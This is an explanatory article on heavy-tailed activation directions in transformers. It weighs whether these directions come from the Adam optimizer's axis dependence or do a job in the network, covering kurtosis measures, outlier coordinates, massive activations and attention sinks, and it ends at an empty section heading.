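# Heavy-Tailed Activation Directions in Transformers: Learned Features or Optimizer Artifacts?

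## Activations, coordinate axes and two ways to measure heavy tails

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises that list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. A histogram of most of them roughly follows a bell curve. But in many trained transformers, a handful of positions in the list hold values tens to thousands of times larger than the rest, often in the same positions whatever the text. Statisticians call a distribution with so many extreme values heavy-tailed.

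Engineers noticed the heavy tails first, because extreme values make it hard to run models in low-precision arithmetic. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network computes and how, care about them because an extreme direction might correspond to something the model has learned to represent. It might also be a by-product of how people build and train these networks, or serve a function in the network that is unrelated to the content of the text. Deciding among these explanations takes a little geometry and one statistic, kurtosis, which the literature uses in two ways.

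### The residual stream and its features

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product back. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each entry is a coordinate (papers also say channel or dimension), and its direction is a native axis, an axis of the basis in which the computer stores the weights.

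A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a word being plural or a passage being in French. Much interpretability work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the vector for a token is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has coordinates if the directions are only nearly perpendicular. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (rarely active), it kept more of them, with some interference between them. They called this superposition. In superposition, there are too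 many features for each to have its own coordinate.

### Why the axes should not matter

The architecture gives a stronger reason to expect nothing special of a residual-stream coordinate. Let *x* be the residual-stream vector of a token and let *R* be a rotation (strictly, any orthogonal matrix, so that *RᵀR* is the identity). Suppose we change the weights of a trained model as follows.

1. Replace every token embedding *e* by *Re*. The stream now starts at *Rx* where it used to start at *x*.
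2. Leave the normalization steps alone. Before each layer reads the stream, the network divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so norm(*Rx*) = *R* norm(*x*).
3. Replace every reading matrix *W*ᵢₙ by *W*ᵢₙ*Rᵀ*. It now receives *R* norm(*x*), the two rotations cancel, and the inside of the layer works on exactly the numbers it had before.
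4. Replace every writing matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ by *RW*ₒᵤₜ, and rotate any bias added to the stream. If the layer used to add *y*, it now adds *Ry*, and the stream goes from *Rx* to *R*(*x* + *y*).
5. Replace the final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, by itself times *Rᵀ*. The last rotation cancels too.

The rotation changes every coordinate of the stream but leaves every prediction the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and used it to compress models. The rotation has to be the same everywhere because each layer adds its output to what is already in the stream.

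The theorem holds approximately in finite-precision arithmetic. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated all the matrices of a trained model in this way. Its test loss, initially about 3.02, changed by less than it does when the model is retrained from a different random start. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, ran a similar check on a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters. The predicted probabilities hardly changed when all the matrices shared one rotation, but shifted markedly when each matrix had a separate random rotation.

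Step 2 fails with most normalization layers because they also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, the per-channel gain. Stretching coordinate 7 and then rotating is not the same as rotating and then stretching coordinate 7, so the rotations no longer cancel. One fix is to build the model without per-channel gains, as in the 2023 experiments, which used a norm with a single learned scale for the whole vector. The other is to multiply the gains into the reading matrices that follow, which removes them from the norm without changing the model's function. *QuaRot* (2024), a method that rotates models so that they tolerate 4-bit arithmetic, does this before it applies any rotation. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, needs one more change because it subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*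 (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, after which the theorem applies.

The normalization also restricts the symmetry to transformations that preserve length. Without it, the symmetry would include every invertible change of coordinates, even those that stretch or shear.

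The coordinate axes do matter inside a transformer layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result separately. These entries are called neurons. For example, the common function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU treats the neuron axes differently from all others, so what the network computes depends on which axes the neurons use.

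Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if its statistics or content differ systematically from those of randomly rotated axes. The architecture makes MLP neurons a privileged basis, though *Toy Models of Superposition* adds that features need not line up with the neurons. The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, or almost none once the gains are set aside. The rotation argument covers only what a finished network computes, so if the stream's native axes still turn out to be privileged, something in training must have made them so. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the axes.

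### Kurtosis across coordinates

To find out whether the axes are special one needs a number that responds to extreme values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

kurtosis = E[(*z* − μ)⁴] / (E[(*z* − μ)²])²

Kurtosis raises deviations to the fourth power, so a few large ones can dominate the sum. A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3 whatever its width, and heavier tails give higher values. Many authors subtract the 3 and report the result as excess kurtosis.

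The formula doesn't specify what *z* ranges over. One choice is the coordinates of a single token's residual-stream vector at a single layer, which gives kurtosis across coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computes this for every layer and position and then averages the results.

If the coordinate axes are arbitrary, the entries of a token's activation vector should be Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah argue this from the geometry of random directions. One can draw a random direction in *d* dimensions by drawing *d* independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length one, because vectors of independent Gaussian numbers are distributed the same way in every direction. The entries of a randomly oriented feature direction therefore behave like a Gaussian sample. Multiplying them by the feature's strength and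 adding up many features keeps the entries Gaussian.

The same number follows without any assumptions about features. Randomly rotating any fixed vector gives it a uniformly random direction. Its expected kurtosis (with the mean taken as zero) is then 3*d*/(*d* + 2), which is 2.994 for *d* = 1,000 coordinates.

Changing one entry in a thousand can raise the kurtosis from about 3 to about 83. If 1,000 entries are drawn from a standard normal distribution and one is then set to 20, the ordinary entries contribute about 999 to the sum of squares and the outlier contributes 400, so the variance is about 1.4. In the sum of fourth powers, the ordinary entries contribute about 3,000 and the outlier 160,000, for an average of about 163. Dividing 163 by 1.4² gives a kurtosis of about 83. A random rotation preserves the vector's length but spreads the outlier over all the axes, at about 20/√1,000,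 or 0.6, on each. The largest entry is then probably around 4, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

Kaul and colleagues analyse the same idealized vector, one outlier plus Gaussian entries, and note that its kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, approaching that number when the outlier is very large. A wider model can therefore have higher kurtosis even if nothing else changes, so raw values from models of different widths need to be compared with care. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model of the GPT-2 design (an early OpenAI language model) trained in the standard way, Kaul and colleagues measured an average kurtosis of about 1,657 at the first token and 352 at the others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also found strongly non-Gaussian values in their own model, but the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, which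 shows that the heavy tails were specific to the native axes.

Arbitrary axes cannot produce a kurtosis well above 3 when it is averaged over many tokens. Meaningful axes can still produce a kurtosis of 3, however, if each coordinate holds exactly one feature and the strengths of all these features vary like Gaussians of equal width. The entries for a token would then look like a Gaussian sample. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah mention this exception and think it unlikely, because they expect many features to be sparse.

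Averaging over tokens can also hide a privileged axis. Suppose one coordinate in a vector of a thousand jumps to 20 on one token in a hundred and otherwise behaves like its neighbours. The vector's kurtosis is 83 on those tokens and 3 on the rest, so the mean is 3.8, and a researcher looking only at the mean could easily miss the axis.

### Kurtosis across tokens

The other choice is to fix a direction, project the vectors of many tokens onto it, and let *z* range over the tokens. This kurtosis across tokens is a property of the direction, and rotating the axes and the direction together does not change it. Independent component analysis, which searches for the least Gaussian projections, concerns tails of this kind.

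Here a heavy tail means that the activation along a direction is usually near zero and occasionally large. Consider a feature that is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, always at the same strength, and exactly zero otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6, which depends on how often the feature is active but not on its strength. A real feature can therefore have no heavy tail if it is active often enough. The excess kurtosis is about 995 for a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, about 95 at 1%, close to zero at 21%, and −2 at 50%, the lowest value any distribution can have.

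In a real network, other features interfere, so the projection is never exactly zero. Adding independent Gaussian noise multiplies the excess kurtosis by the square of the feature's share of the total variance. Suppose a feature of strength 5 is again on for 1% of tokens, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The feature then accounts for about a fifth of the variance, and the excess kurtosis falls from 95 to just under 4.

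Activations can be heavy-tailed by one measure but not the other. A coordinate stuck at 20 on every token raises the kurtosis across coordinates to 83 on each token, but its value never varies, so it has no tail across tokens. A sparse feature along a random direction has a heavy tail across tokens but doesn't show up in the native coordinates. The table gives four cases for a stream of 1,000 coordinates with standard normal noise. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3 in both columns.

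| Case | Kurtosis across coordinates | Kurtosis across tokens, along the direction in question |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate stuck at 20 on every token | 83 on every token | Undefined, as the variance is zero; 3 with a little Gaussian jitter |
| Feature of strength 20 along a random direction, on for 1% of tokens | About 3 | About 63 |
| The same feature along a native axis | 83 on 1% of tokens, 3 on the rest | About 63 |
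| Coordinate at 2,000 on the first of every 1,000 tokens | About 1,000 at the first token, 3 elsewhere | About 1,000 |

Both measures are very large in the bottom row, even though the direction there encodes only whether a token came first, so kurtosis can't be used to determine what a direction represents.

### Outlier coordinates, massive activations and attention sinks

Papers in this literature discuss three phenomena together and often mix up their names. An outlier coordinate has unusually large values on most or all tokens. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates at a few tokens, typically the first. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention despite having little relevant content.

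Outlier coordinates have the longest history. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the earliest evidence to 2021 work on models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) first described them at large scale in *LLM.int8()*. They wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers. The simplest 8-bit scheme rescales all the values so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds the rest to whole numbers. If one value is huge, many of the small ones round to zero. The scheme worked for small models but failed for large ones, and Dettmers and colleagues tried to find out why.

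They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because keeping every coordinate that reached it in higher precision was enough to stop the loss of quality, and they set the share of layers so that the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier. They examined models of up to 13 billion parameters, using three software frameworks to rule out a bug. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions rose from 35% to 75%. The growth was smooth when plotted against how well the models predict text, so the jump may be partly due to measuring scale by parameter count.

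In models with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. These values were up to 20 times larger than those in other coordinates, and in almost every outlier coordinate they were either all positive or all negative. The models depended on these coordinates. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they removed the same number of random coordinates.

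The number of outliers depends heavily on how they are defined and where in the model they are measured. Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the layers' weight matrices, most of which are the residual stream after normalization and scaling by its gains. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured the stream itself. They applied only the threshold of 6 and counted any coordinate that ever crossed it in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters already had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 under this looser rule.

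Massive activations are larger and much rarer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, loosely defined one as a single value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state (the stream after a layer). In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, they found at most four such values among some 40,000 in a short text. These values were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was above 2,000, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appeared only at the first token.

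Newer models also have them. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints meet the definition, and that the highest value in a model ranges from the order of 100 to about 700,000. Whether a model meets the definition can depend heavily on the cut-off. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four that don't, reaches 7,968, but the median at that token is 13.9, so the ratio is only about 570.

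To test whether massive activations are just the most extreme outlier coordinates, Sun and colleagues applied the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, with minor changes, to the two LLaMA2 models. They found 10 outlier coordinates in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none of them carried a massive activation. This is good evidence that the two can be separate, though it comes from only two models of one family. The separation looks less clear in GPT-2 Medium, where Kaul and colleagues show specific coordinates with large values at all positions and the most extreme values at the first token.

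Authors do not agree on the names either. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes the outliers reported by Dettmers and colleagues as the first observation of massive activations. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, distinguish the two and devote an appendix to reconciling the terms. The difference matters for kurtosis because a coordinate that is large and steady on all tokens resembles the top row of the table, while a massive activation resembles the bottom row.

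Attention sinks concern attention directly and activations only indirectly. An attention layer gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and the softmax function makes these weights add up to one. The layer then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token in GPT-2 Medium received 52% of all attention.

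*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats the mismatch between a token's high attention and its slight content as the essential property of a sink. It also gives a numerical test, under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens exceeds the average by a large factor, for instance 1,000. The attention from each token sums to one, so the average total received is also one. With a factor of 1,000, a text shorter than 1,000 tokens therefore cannot contain a sink by this test. Sinks and massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens.

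### Where the axis comes from and what the direction carries

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah began their 2023 paper by separating two questions about the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues had described. The obvious question is what the outliers represent or what purpose they serve. The other, which occurs only to someone who knows the rotation argument, is why they lie along coordinate axes.

Much of the dispute over heavy-tailed directions conflates a direction's content with its alignment to a coordinate axis, but the two need separate explanations. If we randomly rotate the residual stream of a trained model with a strong outlier coordinate, the outlier direction no longer lines up with an axis, and the kurtosis across coordinates falls to 3. But the direction still exists as a mixture of all the coordinates. Each token has the same projection onto it as before, and deleting it would do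 the same damage. Because the rotation removes the alignment without changing the content, the content cannot by itself explain the alignment.

The answers may still be connected, since the process that pushes large values onto an axis could also make them large. Establishing this would take evidence about training. If we learned that Adam places the large values on coordinate 1415 of LLaMA2-7B, we would still not know whether they encode a learned feature, a constant that the attention layers use, or nothing important. Showing that they encode a feature would not explain why that feature sits on one coordinate instead of being spread over all of them.

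## The case that the optimizer creates them

Supporters of the optimizer view use the rotation argument to conclude that, since the architecture has no preferred axes, the preference for certain axes must arise during training, and they attribute it to Adam. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states the premise precisely for an idealized class of residual networks, in which two networks can be equivalent at every layer even though no coordinate of one matches any coordinate of the other.

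An early version of the idea appears in *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture. The company followed Pythia, a public family of language models, through its saved checkpoints. The largest values in the residual stream grew quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. The gradients had much milder tails than the activations, so the outliers had probably built up over many steps rather than in a few extreme updates. Conjecture guessed that Adam and LayerNorm produced them together.

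### Why Adam depends on the axes

Training repeatedly computes the gradient *g*, which gives the slope of the loss (the prediction error) with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves the weights *w* against it, with a learning rate η:

*w* ← *w* − η*g*

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

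*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m̂* / (√*v̂* + ε)

The squaring, square root and division act on each entry separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a constant, typically 10⁻⁸.

If we rotate the weight space by an orthogonal matrix *R*, and the loss surface with it, the weights *w* become *Rw* and the gradient *g* becomes *Rg*. An SGD step from the rotated point ends at *Rw* − η*Rg* = *R*(*w* − η*g*), which is the original result rotated by *R*. The same holds at every later step, so the whole training run is rotated by *R*. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) give this proof in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* and note that it extends to SGD with momentum, which steps along a weighted sum of past gradients.

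For Adam, the proof fails at *v* because squaring the entries of *Rg* does not give *R* times the squared entries of *g*. Other nonlinear functions would cause the same problem. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that a rule applying one fixed function to each entry of the current gradient can be rotation-equivariant only if the function is linear.

An example with two weights shows how Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. On Adam's first step, *m̂* equals *g* and *v̂* equals *g*², so the update is the gradient divided by its own absolute value, which leaves only the signs. If the gradient is (1, 0.1), then Adam steps along (1, 1), ignoring the overall minus sign. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees to point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the same gradient has entries of about 0.78 and −0.64, and the signs are (1, −1). In the original axes, that step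 points along (1, 0). Adam's two steps therefore differ in direction by 45 degrees, even though the loss and starting point are the same. SGD would step along (1, 0.1) in both cases.

A 90-degree rotation would have made no difference, because it only swaps the axes and flips a sign. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that SGD is equivariant under every rotation, but Adam only under reorderings of the axes. Singh adds sign flips to Adam's symmetries. Adam can therefore treat the native axes differently from other directions, but nothing built into it distinguishes coordinate 7 from coordinate 8. Something else, such as the random starting weights, must determine which coordinates become outliers.

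Rotating the residual stream multiplies every matrix that reads from it or writes to it by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the space of weights. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution, every orientation of the stream is equally likely at the start. Rotating the initial weights makes SGD produce the same final model, rotated in the same way, so every orientation is still equally likely after training. In a model without per-channel gains, SGD can therefore put a large value on a native axis only by chance, but this need not be true of Adam.

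Singh measured how soon the difference appears in a small transformer, using a similar symmetry inside attention. An attention head depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both leaves the head's function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of two-layer models on modular addition. The models in each pair started as the same function with differently rotated matrices and saw the same data in the same order. Under Adam, their outputs separated at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than those of a control pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the query-key products were 56% apart. The pairs separated no more than the controls under SGD or under a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights. That version keeps Adam's momentum and adaptive step size and lacks only the separate scaling of each weight,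 which suggests that this scaling causes the separation.

The choice of axes can also change what kind of solution Adam finds. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) found that, in simple classification problems, even a small rotation of the data could make Adam learn a straight decision boundary instead of a better, curved one.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

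Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam as the explanation by elimination. In their 200-million-parameter model, they also considered LayerNorm and finite-precision arithmetic, which might depend on the axes too.

LayerNorm depends on the axes through its mean subtraction and per-channel gains, so Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a normalization that has neither. It performed as well as the LayerNorm model, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same result in models of about 130 million parameters. Even with a normalization that has no learned parameters, kurtosis still rose more than four orders of magnitude above its value at the start of training. The gains therefore aren't needed to produce outliers, though normalization could still contribute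 in ways that don't depend on the axes.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein proposed the arithmetic hypothesis. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so it did not rely on this separation. Rounding might still have mattered during training, because gradients also span many orders of magnitude.

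To test that, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing back, so all the layers worked in one basis while the stream used another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a basis. Neither change limits what the network can compute, because the neighbouring weight matrix can absorb the rotation.

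Both models trained about as well as the original, which is some evidence against the arithmetic hypothesis, since scrambling the axes should have hurt training if it were true. In both, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, rotating the activations into the layers' common basis made the heavy tails reappear, about as heavy as in the original model. If rounding in the stream had caused the outliers, they should have appeared on the stream's own axes. Instead, they appeared on the axes along which the layers store their weights, which are also the axes on which Adam keeps its averages.

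The independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails in its layers' bases, mostly in the early layers. A single layer seems to produce a small effect, and large outliers seem to require many layers acting on the same axes. This fits the optimizer view, but it also means that analyzing a single weight matrix under Adam probably won't explain most of the phenomenon.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the heavy-tailed directions to Adam. It was the strongest axis-dependent operation left after they had excluded the others, but they did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that the cause might be a mechanism they had not considered.

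### Training the same model with SGD

A direct test is to train the same model twice, changing only the optimizer. SGD learns language slowly, so the clearest version of this test uses a very small transformer, with 12 million parameters, and TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis across coordinates rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with SGD with momentum. Both runs reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

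The symmetry argument predicts the flat SGD curve, but the comparison is still a useful test. Both runs used the same architecture, so if normalization or some overlooked part of the model were enough to favour the native axes, the SGD run should have developed outliers too. SGD also ran for far more steps, which gave outliers more time to develop. However, the 16-fold difference in speed means that the two runs differed in more than their treatment of the axes.

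He and colleagues avoided the difference in speed by training attention-free, six-layer residual networks to classify small images, a task on which SGD and Adam learned at similar rates. Adam again gave higher kurtosis, peaking at around 40 in individual layers. In networks with normalization, SGD's kurtosis fell during training.

If the SGD model's kurtosis across coordinates is near 3, the model may have no unusually strong direction, or it may have one that is spread over all the coordinates. Only in the second case would Adam's sole effect be to align that direction with the coordinate axes. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measurement that rotation does not affect, such as the share of the variance along the strongest direction.

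### From axis dependence to heavy tails

It is much easier to show that Adam depends on the axes than to show that it puts large values on a few of them. It isn't obvious how an optimizer could reorient the stream, since the loss is the same in every orientation. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) gives part of an answer. When a change of weights leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component in that direction, so a small SGD step doesn't move the weights that way. Adam rescales the entries of the gradient, which can give the update a component in that direction. In residual networks without nonlinear functions, the paper reports that between 38% and 86% of the length of Adam's updates lay along such directions. Nothing in the loss opposes this drift. But in these networks the drift scrambled the alignment between layers, so drift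 alone does not explain why large values would collect on an axis.

A toy example in *Sliding Networks* (2026) shows that Adam can privilege the native axes without creating heavy tails. The network's output is the average of many products *aᵢwᵢ*, where all the *aᵢ* and *wᵢ* start as independent standard Gaussians and *wᵢ* represents coordinate *i* of the stream. The network has to raise its output to 1. A gradient-descent step adds a multiple of *aᵢ* to *wᵢ*, which leaves the coordinates Gaussian because the sum of two independent Gaussians is Gaussian. Adam's first step, with ε set to zero, adds the learning rate η where *aᵢ* is positive and subtracts it where *aᵢ* is negative. This single step makes the axes special because the coordinates are no longer Gaussian. However, they now follow a mixture of two Gaussians centred on η and −η, whose kurtosis is below the Gaussian value of 3 (2.5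 if η is 1), so the tails are lighter than before.

The best-developed theory of Adam also supports this explanation. Xie and colleagues explain Adam's speed by the infinity norm, which measures a step by its largest entry. Among steps of a given ordinary length, the one that lowers the loss fastest goes straight against the gradient. If we instead limit the largest change to any one weight, the best step changes every weight by the full amount allowed, which gives the sign-only step of the worked example. The allowed steps fill a cube, and the best one runs diagonally to a corner, far from every axis.

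Related results also suggest that Adam leads to more even weights. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, adds a decay of strength λ that pulls the weights towards zero. According to *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), with noise-free gradients it acts like a method that minimizes the loss while keeping every weight below 1/λ in magnitude. In a toy problem in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Adam sent a smaller fraction of neurons along the first axis than gradient descent did. All of this concerns weights, and an activation adds up the effects of thousands of weights, so it doesn't contradict the experiments. However, one could not have predicted a few enormous activation coordinates from sign descent alone.

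A more promising factor is how Adam responds to noise. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) describes the known split of an Adam update into a sign and a magnitude that depends on the gradient's variance. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ across batches, its average step is roughly η/√(1 + σ²/μ²). A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves by about η per step. A weight whose gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 10 moves about a tenth as fast, although under SGD it would move a thousand times faster than the first weight. Adam could therefore enlarge a coordinate that many layers push weakly but consistently in one direction, while SGD would hardly move it. This is a conjecture about outliers, but it would explain why they depend on many layers sharing a basis.

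These differences in speed depend on the native axes. When Maes and colleagues ran Adam in a randomly rotated weight space, its averages of squared gradients became more alike, so the weights moved at more similar rates. The rotation also made a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model train 16% more slowly. Rotations that mixed only the weights feeding the same neuron did no harm. Rotating the stream mixes the weights of the matrices that read from it in this way, so the result fits the finding of Elhage and colleagues that models with a rotated stream train normally. Maes and colleagues also tested three existing assumptions about how the loss depends on the axes, including one based on the infinity norm, and found that none fully accounted for Adam's behaviour.

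The most useful account so far comes from He and colleagues, because it separates the strength of a direction from its alignment. They compute kurtosis slightly differently: they take the root-mean-square value of each coordinate over all tokens, then the fourth moment of these *d* values divided by the square of their second moment. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and *d* when a single coordinate dominates. For *n* tokens, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1, they derive an identity:

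*n*²*d* × kurtosis + Σ (overlaps between different coordinates)² = Σ (overlaps between tokens)²

The overlap of two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, and each token is also paired once with itself. The overlap of two coordinates is the dot product of their values over all the tokens. Rotating the stream leaves the right-hand side unchanged but moves weight between the kurtosis and the coordinate overlaps on the left. Suppose every token has the same vector. If that vector lies along one axis, the kurtosis is *d*. If all its entries are equal, the kurtosis is 1 and the overlaps between coordinates account for the rest of the left-hand side.

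He and colleagues then compared ordinary Adam with optimizers that apply similar scaling in a rotated basis learned during training. The rotated optimizers made the tokens even more similar to one another, which increased the right-hand side, but kurtosis was far lower. Nearly all of the total came from overlaps between coordinates. So a strong direction shared by many tokens can form under either kind of optimizer. In these models at least, ordinary Adam's main contribution seems to be concentrating more of that direction on individual coordinates.

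He et al. also asked which part of each update makes kurtosis grow. If an update changes an activation from *x* to *x* + δ, its fourth power changes by 4*x*³δ + 6*x*²δ² plus smaller terms. The δ² term, unlike the δ term, is never negative, and it is largest where *x* is already large. In models trained without momentum, the squared term drove the growth of the fourth moment. A lower learning rate, a larger ε (which makes Adam behave more like SGD) and a rotated optimizer all reduced it. Since δ is proportional to the learning rate, this would explain why large, separately scaled steps are associated with heavy tails.

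The explanation is incomplete, however. Kurtosis also depends on the second moment, and updates of equal size and random sign in all coordinates would lower a kurtosis that is already high. The updates must therefore be larger, or more consistent, in the coordinates that are already large, and the expansion doesn't explain why. With momentum, as in normal training, the term in δ dominated instead. He et al. say that current theory cannot predict this behaviour.

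### What the optimizer does not settle

The evidence that Adam's separate scaling puts heavy tails on the native axes is strong for small models. It consists of a proof for SGD, a process of elimination at 200 million parameters and a direct comparison at 12 million. Training is too slow to make the same comparison practical for large language models. A changed training recipe can avoid outliers at larger scale. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) reports an excess kurtosis of 0.04 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about 1,819 in standard models.

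Adam alone is probably not enough to create the outliers. He et al. attribute the most extreme ones to the combination of Adam and normalization layers. They also trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer with AdamW, and its average kurtosis peaked at only about 20 before dropping sharply. Language models of similar size and design reached much higher values, so the data or the task must also matter.

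Some supporters of the optimizer view go further and treat the outliers as dispensable. *S2D* (2026), a method for making models easier to compress, holds that the strongest directions in the weights carry meaning but that their extreme magnitudes are mostly artifacts of optimization. Part of its evidence is that rotating the basis removes the outliers without hurting performance. This doesn't show that the model can do without them, because a rotation removes only their alignment with the axes, and the model still uses the same direction. Deleting the outlier coordinates is a better test, and when Dettmers and colleagues did this, the models they tested predicted text far worse.

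Conjecture had similar doubts from the start. In the Pythia models, the outliers were absent from the first blocks, appeared within a few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank again just before the output. To Conjecture, such tight control suggested that the outliers had a function, perhaps supporting attention sinks. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) traced the last-layer outliers to a simple tendency to predict common words, which a model learns from text regardless of which axis represents it.

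## The case that they do a job in the network

Conjecture noticed tight control of the outliers in Pythia, which one would expect if they did a job in the network. On this view, training keeps an outlier in place because later layers compute with it, whether or not it represents anything in the text. Researchers have worked out two such jobs in detail. Massive activations let attention heads do nothing, and outlier coordinates adjust the size of the rest of the vector.

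### How an attention head does nothing

Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the current token's normalized vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors of that token and all earlier ones by two other matrices to get their keys and values.

1. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by a constant, which gives every token *i* a score *sᵢ*.
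2. It turns the scores into weights with softmax: *pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*).
3. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, Σ *pᵢvᵢ*, and a last matrix writes the result to the stream.

Softmax makes the weights all positive and add up to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. A head that links pronouns to names, for example, has nothing to contribute at most tokens. If it spread its weight over irrelevant tokens, it would add a mixture of their contents to the stream. It can avoid this by putting nearly all the weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero. This is the no-op ("no operation") account of attention sinks, which Su and colleagues describe as widely discussed.

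Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) state this argument as a lemma in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*. Suppose one token's value vector has length at most *c*₀, while all the others have a component of at least *c*₁ along some shared direction. For the head's output to have length at most δ, where δ is below *c*₁, the attention weight on that one token must be at least (*c*₁ − δ)/(*c*₀ + *c*₁). With *c*₁ = 1, *c*₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the minimum weight is 86%. The proof depends on the shared direction because otherwise the values of irrelevant tokens could cancel one another, and the head could output nothing without a sink.

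### From a massive activation to a sink

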